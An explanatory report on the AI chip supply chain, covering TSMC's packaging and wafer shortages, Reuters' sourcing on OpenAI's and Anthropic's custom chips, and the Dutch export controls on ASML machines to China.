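# Reuters' reporting on the AI chip supply chain: TSMC, ASML, Huawei and AI labs' own chips

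## How are AI chips made, and how far does TSMC limit supply?

Reuters is a London-based international news agency that sells its reports to newspapers, broadcasters, websites and financial firms. Its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) chips follows a small set of companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their circuits. Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC are China's main hope of making its own AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also started work on their own chips. Investors trade on Reuters' reports and governments rely on them, although many of the reports are based on unnamed sources.

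An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. AI companies need very large numbers of these chips, both for training (teaching a model from data) and for inference (running the trained model to answer requests). The supply of chips therefore limits how much computing power these companies can add in a year.

### From design to data centre

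The companies that sell AI chips mostly do not make them. Nvidia designs the largest share. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated for the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, followed by Google's and Amazon's. Once engineers finish a design, they send it for its first manufacture to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, in a step called tape-out. The designer then cannot easily switch foundries, because a circuit laid out for one foundry's process needs extensive rework before another can make it. Designers settle most chips one to three years in advance, according to *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce.

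The foundry uses lithography to print the circuits onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. A machine projects a pattern with light, other machines etch and coat the wafer, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer patterns, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres: 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and now 2nm. These names don't correspond to any measured length on the chip.

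Saws then cut the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that do the computing. A wafer holds hundreds of phone processors, but only about sixty dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 26 by 33 millimetres. AI processors come close to that size. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that AI chips of every type have very large dies. Larger dies also lower the yield, the share of dies that work, because a single defect ruins more silicon.

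High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and consists of stacked memory dies that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. For some work, the memory matters as much as the processor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a large language model on Nvidia hardware and found that the speed of moving data in and out of memory usually limits how fast the model can write out an answer.

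Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a wafer-sized layer of very fine wiring. It then cuts the assemblies apart and attaches each one to a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Because the dies and memory are mounted on a wafer, the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers a month. It counts chip production the same way, but those are different wafers, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

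Server makers mount the finished packages on boards and install the boards in racks, which go to the data centres of cloud companies and AI developers. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems link 72 chips in a rack. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, containing about 3.4 million chips.

### What a Reuters report rests on

Much of Reuters' reporting on chipmakers comes from named sources, such as quarterly results, executives' answers to analysts, regulatory filings and slides. *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (Lee, 2026) is typical. Wen-Yee Lee wrote it on 14 May from presentation materials for a TSMC technology symposium that day. Every number in it is TSMC's, and many are forecasts. Reuters established that TSMC made these statements but did not independently verify the figures.

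Reuters labels a story "exclusive" when it says it is the first to report it, and the sources are often anonymous. "Two people familiar with the matter" means that two people with some access to the facts spoke to the reporter. They may be employees, suppliers, bankers or officials, and they may have reasons to want the story out. Both may also have learned it in the same meeting, in which case the second person adds less confirmation than an independent source would. If the story is about a plan, they can at best describe the plan as it stood when they saw it.

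"Declined to comment" means that the company had a chance to answer and did not take it. Many companies decline as a matter of policy, whether a story is right or wrong, so declining does not confirm the story, though readers tend to think it does. "Did not immediately respond" is even less informative, because the company may not have had time to answer before the reporter's deadline. When Reuters writes that it "could not verify" something, it is reporting a claim from another outlet, a document or an interested party without vouching for it.

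Other outlets repeated Lee's story without adding evidence for the forecast. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it in full. TrendForce's news desk repeated the figures the same day, crediting Reuters, in *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, and used one of them again a month later in *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Someone searching for the forecast will find all of these pages, but they all rely on one reporter's reading of one set of slides. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), attributed the growth rates to a TSMC vice president, B. Z. Tien. This second link to TSMC makes it nearly certain that the company gave the forecast, but has no bearing on whether the forecast is any good.

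Figures can also change meaning when other outlets repeat them. Lee reported that TSMC expected CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. TVBS News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported that capacity would grow at that rate "over the next several years", which implies far more growth to come, since most of the period Lee gave had passed by May 2026.

### Packaging first, then wafers

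The shortage began in 2023, in packaging. On the July 2023 earnings call, Wei told analysts that TSMC had no problem producing wafers, but that its CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight and could hardly meet all of its customers' needs. He expected the tightness to ease towards the end of 2024, and TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity that year. Wafers were available because the rest of the business was in a slump. TSMC expected its 2023 revenue to fall by about 10% and was holding capital spending to the low end of its $32 billion to $36 billion range. Server AI processors brought in about 6% of revenue.

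Two months later Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, predicted a longer wait for relief. He told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that CoWoS was in short supply, not AI chips, and that TSMC could meet about 80% of customers' needs, Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC*. Liu expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months, which pointed to early 2025. In October 2024 TSMC said that CoWoS capacity was doubling that year and would double again in 2025, and zohaibahd reported in *TSMC admits it can't produce enough AI chips as demand outpaces supply* that demand still exceeded supply.

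TSMC expanded capacity as promised, but the promised relief did not follow. TSMC also raised its targets. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reports the growth rate TSMC planned two years before it announced the 80% figure. Monthly output is less certain. Wei declined to give an analyst an exact number in 2023, and the available counts come from unnamed people or from investors. The earliest count in the table below is from *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, in which Tom's Hardware warned that its information was unofficial and might be wrong. Tom's Hardware also reported a plan for at most 16,600 wafers a month by the end of 2024. By February 2024, CNA's sources, cited by Taiwan News, expected twice that.

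| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 8,000 | unofficial sources, in Tom's Hardware |
| December 2023 | about 15,000 | CNA's unnamed sources, in Taiwan News |
| Late 2024 (expected) | 33,000 to 35,000 | CNA's unnamed sources, in Taiwan News |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000 to 140,000 | Economic Daily News, relayed by TrendForce |

The last row comes from Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, though people often credit it to TrendForce. TrendForce's news desk, which works separately from its analysts, only relayed the figure. The rows are still fairly consistent with each other. Doubling 15,000 in 2024 and again in 2025 gives 60,000, and another doubling gives 120,000.

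By 2026 leading-edge wafers had run short too. In April, TrendForce attributed the shortage to AI chips and high-end phone and PC processors needing the same 3nm production lines. AI chips were moving from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, while the phone and PC processors had not yet moved to 2nm in large numbers. Samsung and Intel lagged behind TSMC at 3nm, and few designers could have switched anyway because they commit so early. Meanwhile, the packaging shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials.

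The shortage affected some buyers more than others. TrendForce found that Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google's delays in securing key components held back its growth. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had won a larger share of 3nm capacity.

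Wei's statements grew stronger over the year. In July 2026, Wei said the gap in advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). According to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wei said on 15 October that the gap between supply and demand was still very large, and could not judge whether it would widen or narrow as TSMC expanded and customers kept raising their requests.

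TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier, and its net profit rose 68.7% to a record NT$763.06 billion. The 3nm node accounted for 33% of wafer revenue, 5nm for 28%, 7nm for 10% and the new 2nm node for 8%. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of revenue, up from 44% in the second quarter of 2023. Gross margin was 66.4%, slightly lower than in the previous quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed to growing shipments of 2nm chips. TSMC expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion.

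Results stories like these often use Reuters as the source for the analyst forecast they compare profits with. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), a report in the South Korean outlet iNews24, cites Reuters for a profit forecast of NT$746.3 billion, which the financial data firm LSEG compiled from 16 analysts. TSMC's profit was about 2% higher than that forecast.

TSMC's capital spending has risen with demand, but more slowly. In January 2026 the company planned to spend up to $56 billion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. By October the range was $60 billion to $64 billion, roughly twice the 2023 level. This spending does little to increase current supply. In October TSMC announced another 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which will start production in the first half of 2028, Qianer Liu reported in *TSMC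 to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. TSMC's second Arizona factory is ahead of its original schedule and should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

Packaging was clearly the tighter limit on supply in 2023 and 2024. In late 2026 both packaging and wafers constrain supply, but wafers are probably the tighter limit, because buyers can get packaging elsewhere and have no comparable alternative for 3nm wafers. SPIL in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States take TSMC's packaging overflow. Intel sells a rival method, EMIB, though TSMC may well have made the chips that Intel packages. Economic Daily News expected outside packagers to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's own packaging capacity in 2026. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC's management welcomed such competitors at the July call because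 packaging was short and more of it would help TSMC sell wafers.

This is not settled, though. DIGITIMES's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* bases its description of CoWoS on the same July call. 3nm capacity is also growing quickly, and TrendForce expects the worldwide total to overtake that of 5nm and 4nm combined by the end of 2026.

### How a shortage outlasts 19-fold growth

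TSMC forecast growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would mean an increase of at least about 19-fold over the five years (1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9).

Another figure in Lee's Reuters story explains much of this. TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. Over the same four years, growth of 80% a year multiplies packaging capacity by 10.5. One figure counts processor wafers and the other counts packaging, but on TSMC's own numbers the two have grown at almost the same rate, so a gap that existed near the start would remain. Scattered estimates of the gap fit this surprisingly well. Liu's September 2023 figure of 80% of needs met implies a 20% shortfall, and investors cited by Economic Daily News in June 2026 also put the gap at around 20%.

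TSMC also planned for less demand than it got. On a call in July 2023, it forecast that revenue from server AI processors would grow by close to 50% a year for five years. An analyst asked how TSMC could tell whether orders were real when customers were racing to book capacity, and Liu replied that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" to the long term. His caution was reasonable in a year of falling revenue, but factories take years to build, so caution in 2023 means fewer production lines in 2026. The analyst's concern still applies. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so some of the gap that Wei describes may come from inflated orders.

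Wafer capacity can rise steeply while the number of finished chips rises much less, because AI chips are getting larger. TrendForce says every new AI chip takes up more wafer and more packaging than the last. TSMC now mass-produces CoWoS packages with an area of five reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. It plans a 14-reticle version with 20 memory stacks for 2028. Each of those will take up 2.8 times the area, so a packaging wafer will yield just over a third as many units.

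Forecasts of relief differ. The investors cited in Economic Daily News expected the packaging gap to halve, to about 10%, by the end of 2026. TrendForce's analysts expect the severe shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027, helped by the overflow of work to other packagers and by TSMC's plan to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by then. If that 60% is growth on 2026, capacity would reach roughly 190,000 to 225,000 wafers a month, a slower rate of growth than the average of the preceding years. TrendForce's forecast looks safer, because TSMC itself has twice named a date for relief and missed it. TSMC's building plans also suggest that it expects the need to last. Qin and Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that two more packaging plants are planned in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, on a site whose infrastructure will not be complete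 until 2031.

Wafer counts understate how fast computing power grows, because the chips also improve. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated for Epoch AI in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds and packaging capacity grows by 80% a year, doubling about every 14 months, each unit of packaging capacity will carry nearly 40% more computing power every year. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPU chips that Broadcom ships rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gain is larger for some uses. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power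 rose 2.6-fold.

Demand seems to be growing even faster than that. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, was rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process them was rising 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples every year. Epoch AI called the estimates highly uncertain. It also estimated that capacity at the end of 2025 was still enough to serve all the world's traffic with a large open model, provided that requests were not very long.

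Computing power has grown very fast despite TSMC's limit. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, the year Wei and Liu were apologising for CoWoS. Growth has been slower since. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

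## Why are OpenAI and Anthropic working on chips of their own?

To deal with the chip shortage, OpenAI first considered raising money for a network of its own foundries, where it would manufacture chips. *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition*, a Reuters exclusive of 29 October 2024 that cited unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had dropped the idea for the time being because of the cost and time involved. OpenAI would instead design chips and leave the manufacturing to TSMC.

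The sources also said that OpenAI had been working for months with Broadcom, an American chip company, on a chip for inference. OpenAI had secured TSMC capacity through Broadcom to make the chip in 2026, though the sources warned that the date could change. The chip team had about 20 people. Its leaders, including Thomas Norrie and Richard Ho, had built Google's AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs). OpenAI also planned to use AMD's MI300X chips, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, alongside its Nvidia chips. It was wary of hiring Nvidia's engineers because it wanted good relations with Nvidia, the supplier of the next-generation Blackwell chips.

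Money was one motive. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and computing was its largest expense. OpenAI, AMD and TSMC declined to comment on the story, and Broadcom did not immediately respond. Broadcom's shares closed up more than 4.5% that day, and AMD's, which had already been rising that morning, closed up 3.7%.

Reuters has since taken more credit for the Broadcom story than it did at the time. In October 2024 it noted that The Information, a technology news site, had reported on OpenAI's talks with Broadcom. Four months later it wrote that Reuters had first reported OpenAI's plans with Broadcom. In October 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ also described the tie-up as "first reported by Reuters last year" in *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*. Both outlets can be right, because The Information reported talks, while Reuters reported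 a chip in development with factory capacity secured. But the later stories leave out The Information's earlier report.

### What Broadcom does, and what a tape-out involves

A company designing its first AI chip decides how many arithmetic units the chip has and how they connect to memory and to each other. Broadcom turns that architecture into a layout a foundry can manufacture. It also supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, which are very important when tens of thousands of chips work together. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* describes the same division of labour for Google's TPUs, and TSMC manufactures the chips in both cases. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Meta and Amazon also hire Broadcom or its rival Marvell because this expertise is hard to build up in-house.

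The next step is the tape-out. Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, an exclusive of 10 February 2025, reports that a tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the finished chip arrives about six months later unless the customer pays much more for faster production. If the chip doesn't work, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again, which can easily take another six months.

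At that point, Reuters' sources said OpenAI would finalise its design "in the next few months" and have TSMC make the chip on its 3nm process. Ho's team had grown to 40. The sources expected the chip to have a limited role at first and saw it partly as a bargaining tool with other suppliers. The story is unclear about the chip's purpose. It calls the chip "training-focused", but also says that it could both train and run models and that OpenAI would mainly use it to run them. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI Reportedly Turning to Broadcom for Custom AI Chips*, was still describing a chip for training.

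### From the plan to Jalapeño

On 13 October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership and plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. AI companies often measure orders by the electricity the equipment will draw, and 10 gigawatts is roughly what 8 million American households use. The companies had signed a term sheet, or outline of a deal, for the racks (OpenAI, 2025). They gave no price, and it was not clear how OpenAI would pay.

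OpenAI unveiled the chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. It is designed for inference, as Reuters had reported in 2024. According to OpenAI (2026), samples were already running one of its coding models in the lab at the intended speed and power. Two months later, the company let the chip research firm SemiAnalysis into its labs to watch the tests. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the tape-out to November 2025 and write that engineers had worked with physical chips for about three months by late August. We can check Reuters' two exclusives against these dates.

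| What Reuters reported | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024: an inference chip, built with Broadcom | OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled one in June 2026 |
| October 2024: TSMC makes the first chip in 2026 | OpenAI had working samples by June 2026 |
| February 2025: 3nm process, high-bandwidth memory, systolic array (a grid of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours) | Correct on all three |
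| February 2025: final design within a few months | Tape-out in November 2025, by Shan and colleagues' account |
| February 2025: possible first tests later that year | Tests in 2026 |
| February 2025: mass production in 2026 | Small numbers planned for 2026, volume in 2027 |

Reuters' sources correctly described what OpenAI was building but were too optimistic about the schedule. Reuters attached conditions to the schedule both times, and a delay of some months is ordinary for a first chip.

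OpenAI aims to first deploy its chip at the end of 2026, but the quantities will be small. Hertz (2026) reported in *Meet Jalapeño* that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described late 2026 as "small prototype development" and said production would rise in 2027 and reach full output in the first half of 2028. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output to come at the end of that year. They also found that the foundry was already producing a revised version that is about 25% more efficient. In late August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing to operate it at scale.

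The most recent account of Jalapeño's status is a 21 November article on the Chinese portal Sina Finance, *OpenAI自研的Jalapeño推理芯片，什么时候才能量产商用？* (桌面研究所, 2026). It describes the first small deployment as still to come and places the wider one in 2027. The article is weak evidence because a notice at the end says that AI wrote it from public information, so OpenAI could have installed its first racks without the article reflecting it.

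### Did OpenAI abandon an earlier design?

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Counting back from November 2025 would put the start of the design in February 2025, the month Reuters reported that the design was nearly final. Reuters' story on the June unveiling attributes the nine-month figure to OpenAI and does not mention the earlier report.

One explanation is that OpenAI scrapped a first design and started again, though the evidence for this is not strong. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "blank-slate" design, and the training-focused chip in Reuters' February story could be a discarded predecessor. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip engineering conference, describes a project that moved quickly once OpenAI had concluded that inference needed a purpose-built chip. But OpenAI uses "blank-slate" to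 mean that it did not adapt the chip from an accelerator for older kinds of AI work, which does not imply that it discarded a design of its own.

More likely, there was one project, and the nine months cover only its later part. Shan and colleagues put the start of design work in mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to the tape-out. The timeline OpenAI showed at the conference begins with an architecture concept in late 2024. The engineers froze the chip's logic in 2025 and taped it out late that year. Jalapeño also has the same lead engineer, partner, process node, memory and basic architecture as the chip Reuters described in February 2025. Reuters' sources may have mistaken a settled architecture for a nearly finished design, or repeated an internal schedule that slipped.

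It is not known whether OpenAI abandoned an earlier design, since neither OpenAI nor Broadcom appears to have addressed the question. The answer affects how impressive the nine-month development time is. OpenAI believes this was the fastest development of any high-performance custom chip, and credits its own AI models with part of the speed. Measured from the first hiring, the project took almost twice as long, which Shan and colleagues still consider extremely fast.

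### The complaint about Nvidia's speed

A chip of its own could also make OpenAI's products faster. Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives*, an exclusive published on 2 February 2026, cited eight sources who said OpenAI had been looking for alternatives since 2025. Seven said Nvidia's hardware was too slow at producing answers for some kinds of work, such as writing software.

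The cause is a memory bottleneck, because Nvidia's and AMD's processors have to fetch data from memory outside the processor die. OpenAI therefore looked for chips with large amounts of SRAM, a faster and more expensive memory built into the same silicon as the processor. It talked to two startups that make such chips, Cerebras and Groq. OpenAI's deal with Cerebras was announced in January. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its chip designers, which ended OpenAI's talks with Groq, according to one source.

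Eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but not all of them support every detail. Only one source said that OpenAI wanted the new hardware to cover about 10% of its future inference needs, and only one said that staff blamed Nvidia's chips for some of the weakness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. If the 10% figure is right, the complaint was narrow, and OpenAI was content to leave about 90% of its inference on other hardware.

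Nvidia replied that customers chose it for inference because it offered the best performance and total cost at scale. OpenAI replied that Nvidia powered the vast majority of its inference fleet and gave the best performance per dollar. Two days before the story ran, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed a report of tension between the companies as "nonsense".

These replies are consistent with what the sources said about speed, because a system that handles many users' requests together can be the cheapest way to produce answers but still respond slowly to each user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters on 30 January that customers would highly value speed for coding, and that the Cerebras deal would help provide it.

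Jalapeño later showed how much room for improvement there was. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three large models whose weights anyone can download. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño delivered complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner and, at peak throughput, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. It used high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, which showed that a chip could answer faster without being loaded with SRAM.

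Shan and colleagues argue that Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than the older Blackwell, because Rubin was starting to reach customers while Jalapeño existed only as samples. Jalapeño still produced more text per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, and about the same amount per dollar. But the tests used short, single exchanges, which strain the whole system less than the long chains of steps that AI agents go through.

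### Anthropic starts later

Anthropic had less reason to worry about Nvidia because it already used Google's and Amazon's chips to develop and run its Claude models, but it was still short of chips. Its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. On 9 April, Cherney and Seetharaman (2026), in *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say*, reported for Reuters that the company was exploring a chip of its own. They cited three sources, one of whom said that Anthropic had no dedicated team or specific design. The company might still decide only to buy chips. Anthropic declined to comment.

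By July, Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had talked to Samsung about manufacturing it, according to three people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2nm process and advanced packaging, and was speaking to several chip design companies. TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026) summarized both reports and noted that Anthropic was still working out what the chip should do.

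In August Anthropic announced that it was hiring an in-house team to design chips for Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude* presents this as confirmation of the April exclusive. The announcement did confirm Anthropic's interest, but the company was still undecided in April, so the decision to build a team was new. Anthropic gave no timetable and named no manufacturer. It said it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

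### What a custom chip saves, and what it still needs

Reuters' stories on Anthropic, citing industry sources, put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. Its February 2025 exclusive on OpenAI gave the same figure for one version of a chip in an ambitious programme, and said software and surrounding equipment could double it. The same people may well have supplied the figure each time.

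Even the doubled figure is small compared with what these companies spend on computing. Analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. If a custom chip cost $1 billion to develop and replaced purchases on the 2026 scale, a saving of about 5% would cover that cost in a year. Smaller companies could not spread the cost over such large purchases, which is why only very large buyers design their own chips.

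Part of the saving comes from Broadcom's profit margin, which is high but lower than Nvidia's. Tan told Reuters that rising memory prices were also reducing what Broadcom earned on custom chips. The rest of the saving has to come from a better design, which is much less certain. Microsoft and Meta have struggled for years to produce satisfactory chips. Jalapeño only tied with Rubin on cost, which suggests that a good custom chip may save little against Nvidia's newest product at first. OpenAI could still lower Jalapeño's costs with speculative decoding, which the Rubin results relied on and Jalapeño had not yet used. In this technique, the main model checks a quick draft of the next few words. Shan and colleagues estimate that it cuts the cost of generating text three- to fivefold.

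The chip can also help in price negotiations, even in small numbers. Reuters' sources made this point in February 2025, and the chip analysis firm TechInsights repeats it in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. A supplier has more reason to offer a good price to a customer with a working alternative.

Designing its own chip has not made OpenAI independent of suppliers. Broadcom's Tan told reporters that companies hoping to lead in AI should not rely on another firm's processors, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, but Broadcom profits when they take that advice. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training, and TechInsights puts their partnership at up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Ho said OpenAI needed Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Jalapeño together, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI now also depends on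 Broadcom, which does the same work on Jalapeño as on the Google chips that Anthropic uses.

A custom chip does not increase the supply of wafers. OpenAI's Jalapeño has a single compute die of the largest printable size, which TSMC makes on its 3nm process and joins to memory with CoWoS. The compute dies in Nvidia's Rubin are about the same size and use the same process. For each Jalapeño die it makes, TSMC can therefore make roughly one fewer Rubin die. OpenAI gains a claim on TSMC's capacity that does not go through Nvidia, but this leaves less for other buyers.

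Jalapeño's low power use may increase demand for wafers. Shan and colleagues argue that OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres rather than money or floor space, so it wants the most work from each megawatt. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, against 900 to 1,150 watts for each Rubin compute die. Counting only the chips' own power, a data centre with a fixed supply could hold about 1.3 to 1.6 times as many Jalapeño dies as Rubin compute dies. OpenAI would therefore need more silicon to get more answers from the same electricity.

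The 10 gigawatts in the full Broadcom agreement could power at most about 14 million Jalapeño chips, at 700 watts each. With about sixty dies on a wafer, TSMC would have to process nearly 240,000 wafers to make them, even if none of the dies were faulty. The real number will be lower, because cooling, networking and other equipment also use electricity, and later generations of the chip will have different sizes and power needs.

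Anthropic's talks with Samsung are more promising because they could add to the total supply of chips instead of redistributing it. A chip that Samsung both manufactured and packaged would not need TSMC's wafers or CoWoS. But Samsung has lagged behind TSMC in advanced manufacturing, so Anthropic might get fewer working chips from each wafer. The chip would also still need high-bandwidth memory, and AI has caused a surge in demand for it.

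## What do the Dutch export restrictions on ASML keep from China?

The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019, and since 2023 it has also restricted ASML's better DUV machines. TSMC and Samsung, the foundries that OpenAI and Anthropic have approached about chips of their own, both use EUV machines for their most advanced work. China has responded by getting more out of the DUV machines it already owns and by trying to build machines of its own.

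### Why the light source matters

The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. For evenly spaced lines, half the distance from one line to the next can't be less than a quarter of the wavelength divided by the aperture. This limit is a physical length, unlike the nanometre figure in a node name. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and at the standard aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

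EUV light is hard to produce and steer. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. A machine therefore needs a powerful source and nearly perfect optics. ASML's most advanced systems weigh 180 tons, and its EUV machines cost around $250 million each.

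A foundry can print below the DUV limit by splitting a dense pattern between several exposures. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, and then puts the wafer back in the machine to print the lines between them. Alternatively, it can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two finer lines in its place.

Each round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning, so wafers spend longer in the factory. Each new pattern also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and every pass is another chance to ruin a die. If 99% of dies survived each pass, a chip with ten fine layers would have a yield of about 90% with one pass per layer, but only about 67% with four. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with repeated DUV exposures, which lowers its yields.

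### What ASML can still sell

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the United States began pressing the Netherlands over EUV that year. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied hard against the sale. The Dutch government did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019. According to ASML, no EUV machine has ever gone to China.

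The DUV controls followed an agreement with Washington and Tokyo. Since 1 September 2023, a Dutch regulation has required a licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. ASML could still ship some of them to China under licences it already held, but late that year the government partly revoked one covering two models (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

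In September 2024 the Netherlands extended the requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML already needed a US licence to ship these to advanced Chinese factories, so the change mostly moved the decision from Washington to The Hague. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment.

| Equipment | Position for China |
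|---|---|
| EUV machines | Effectively banned: the Dutch government does not license them |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV | Dutch licence needed since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion DUV | Dutch licence needed since September 2024 |
| Older DUV machines that work without the water film | ASML can sell them without such a licence |
| Machines already in China | ASML still earns money from maintaining them |

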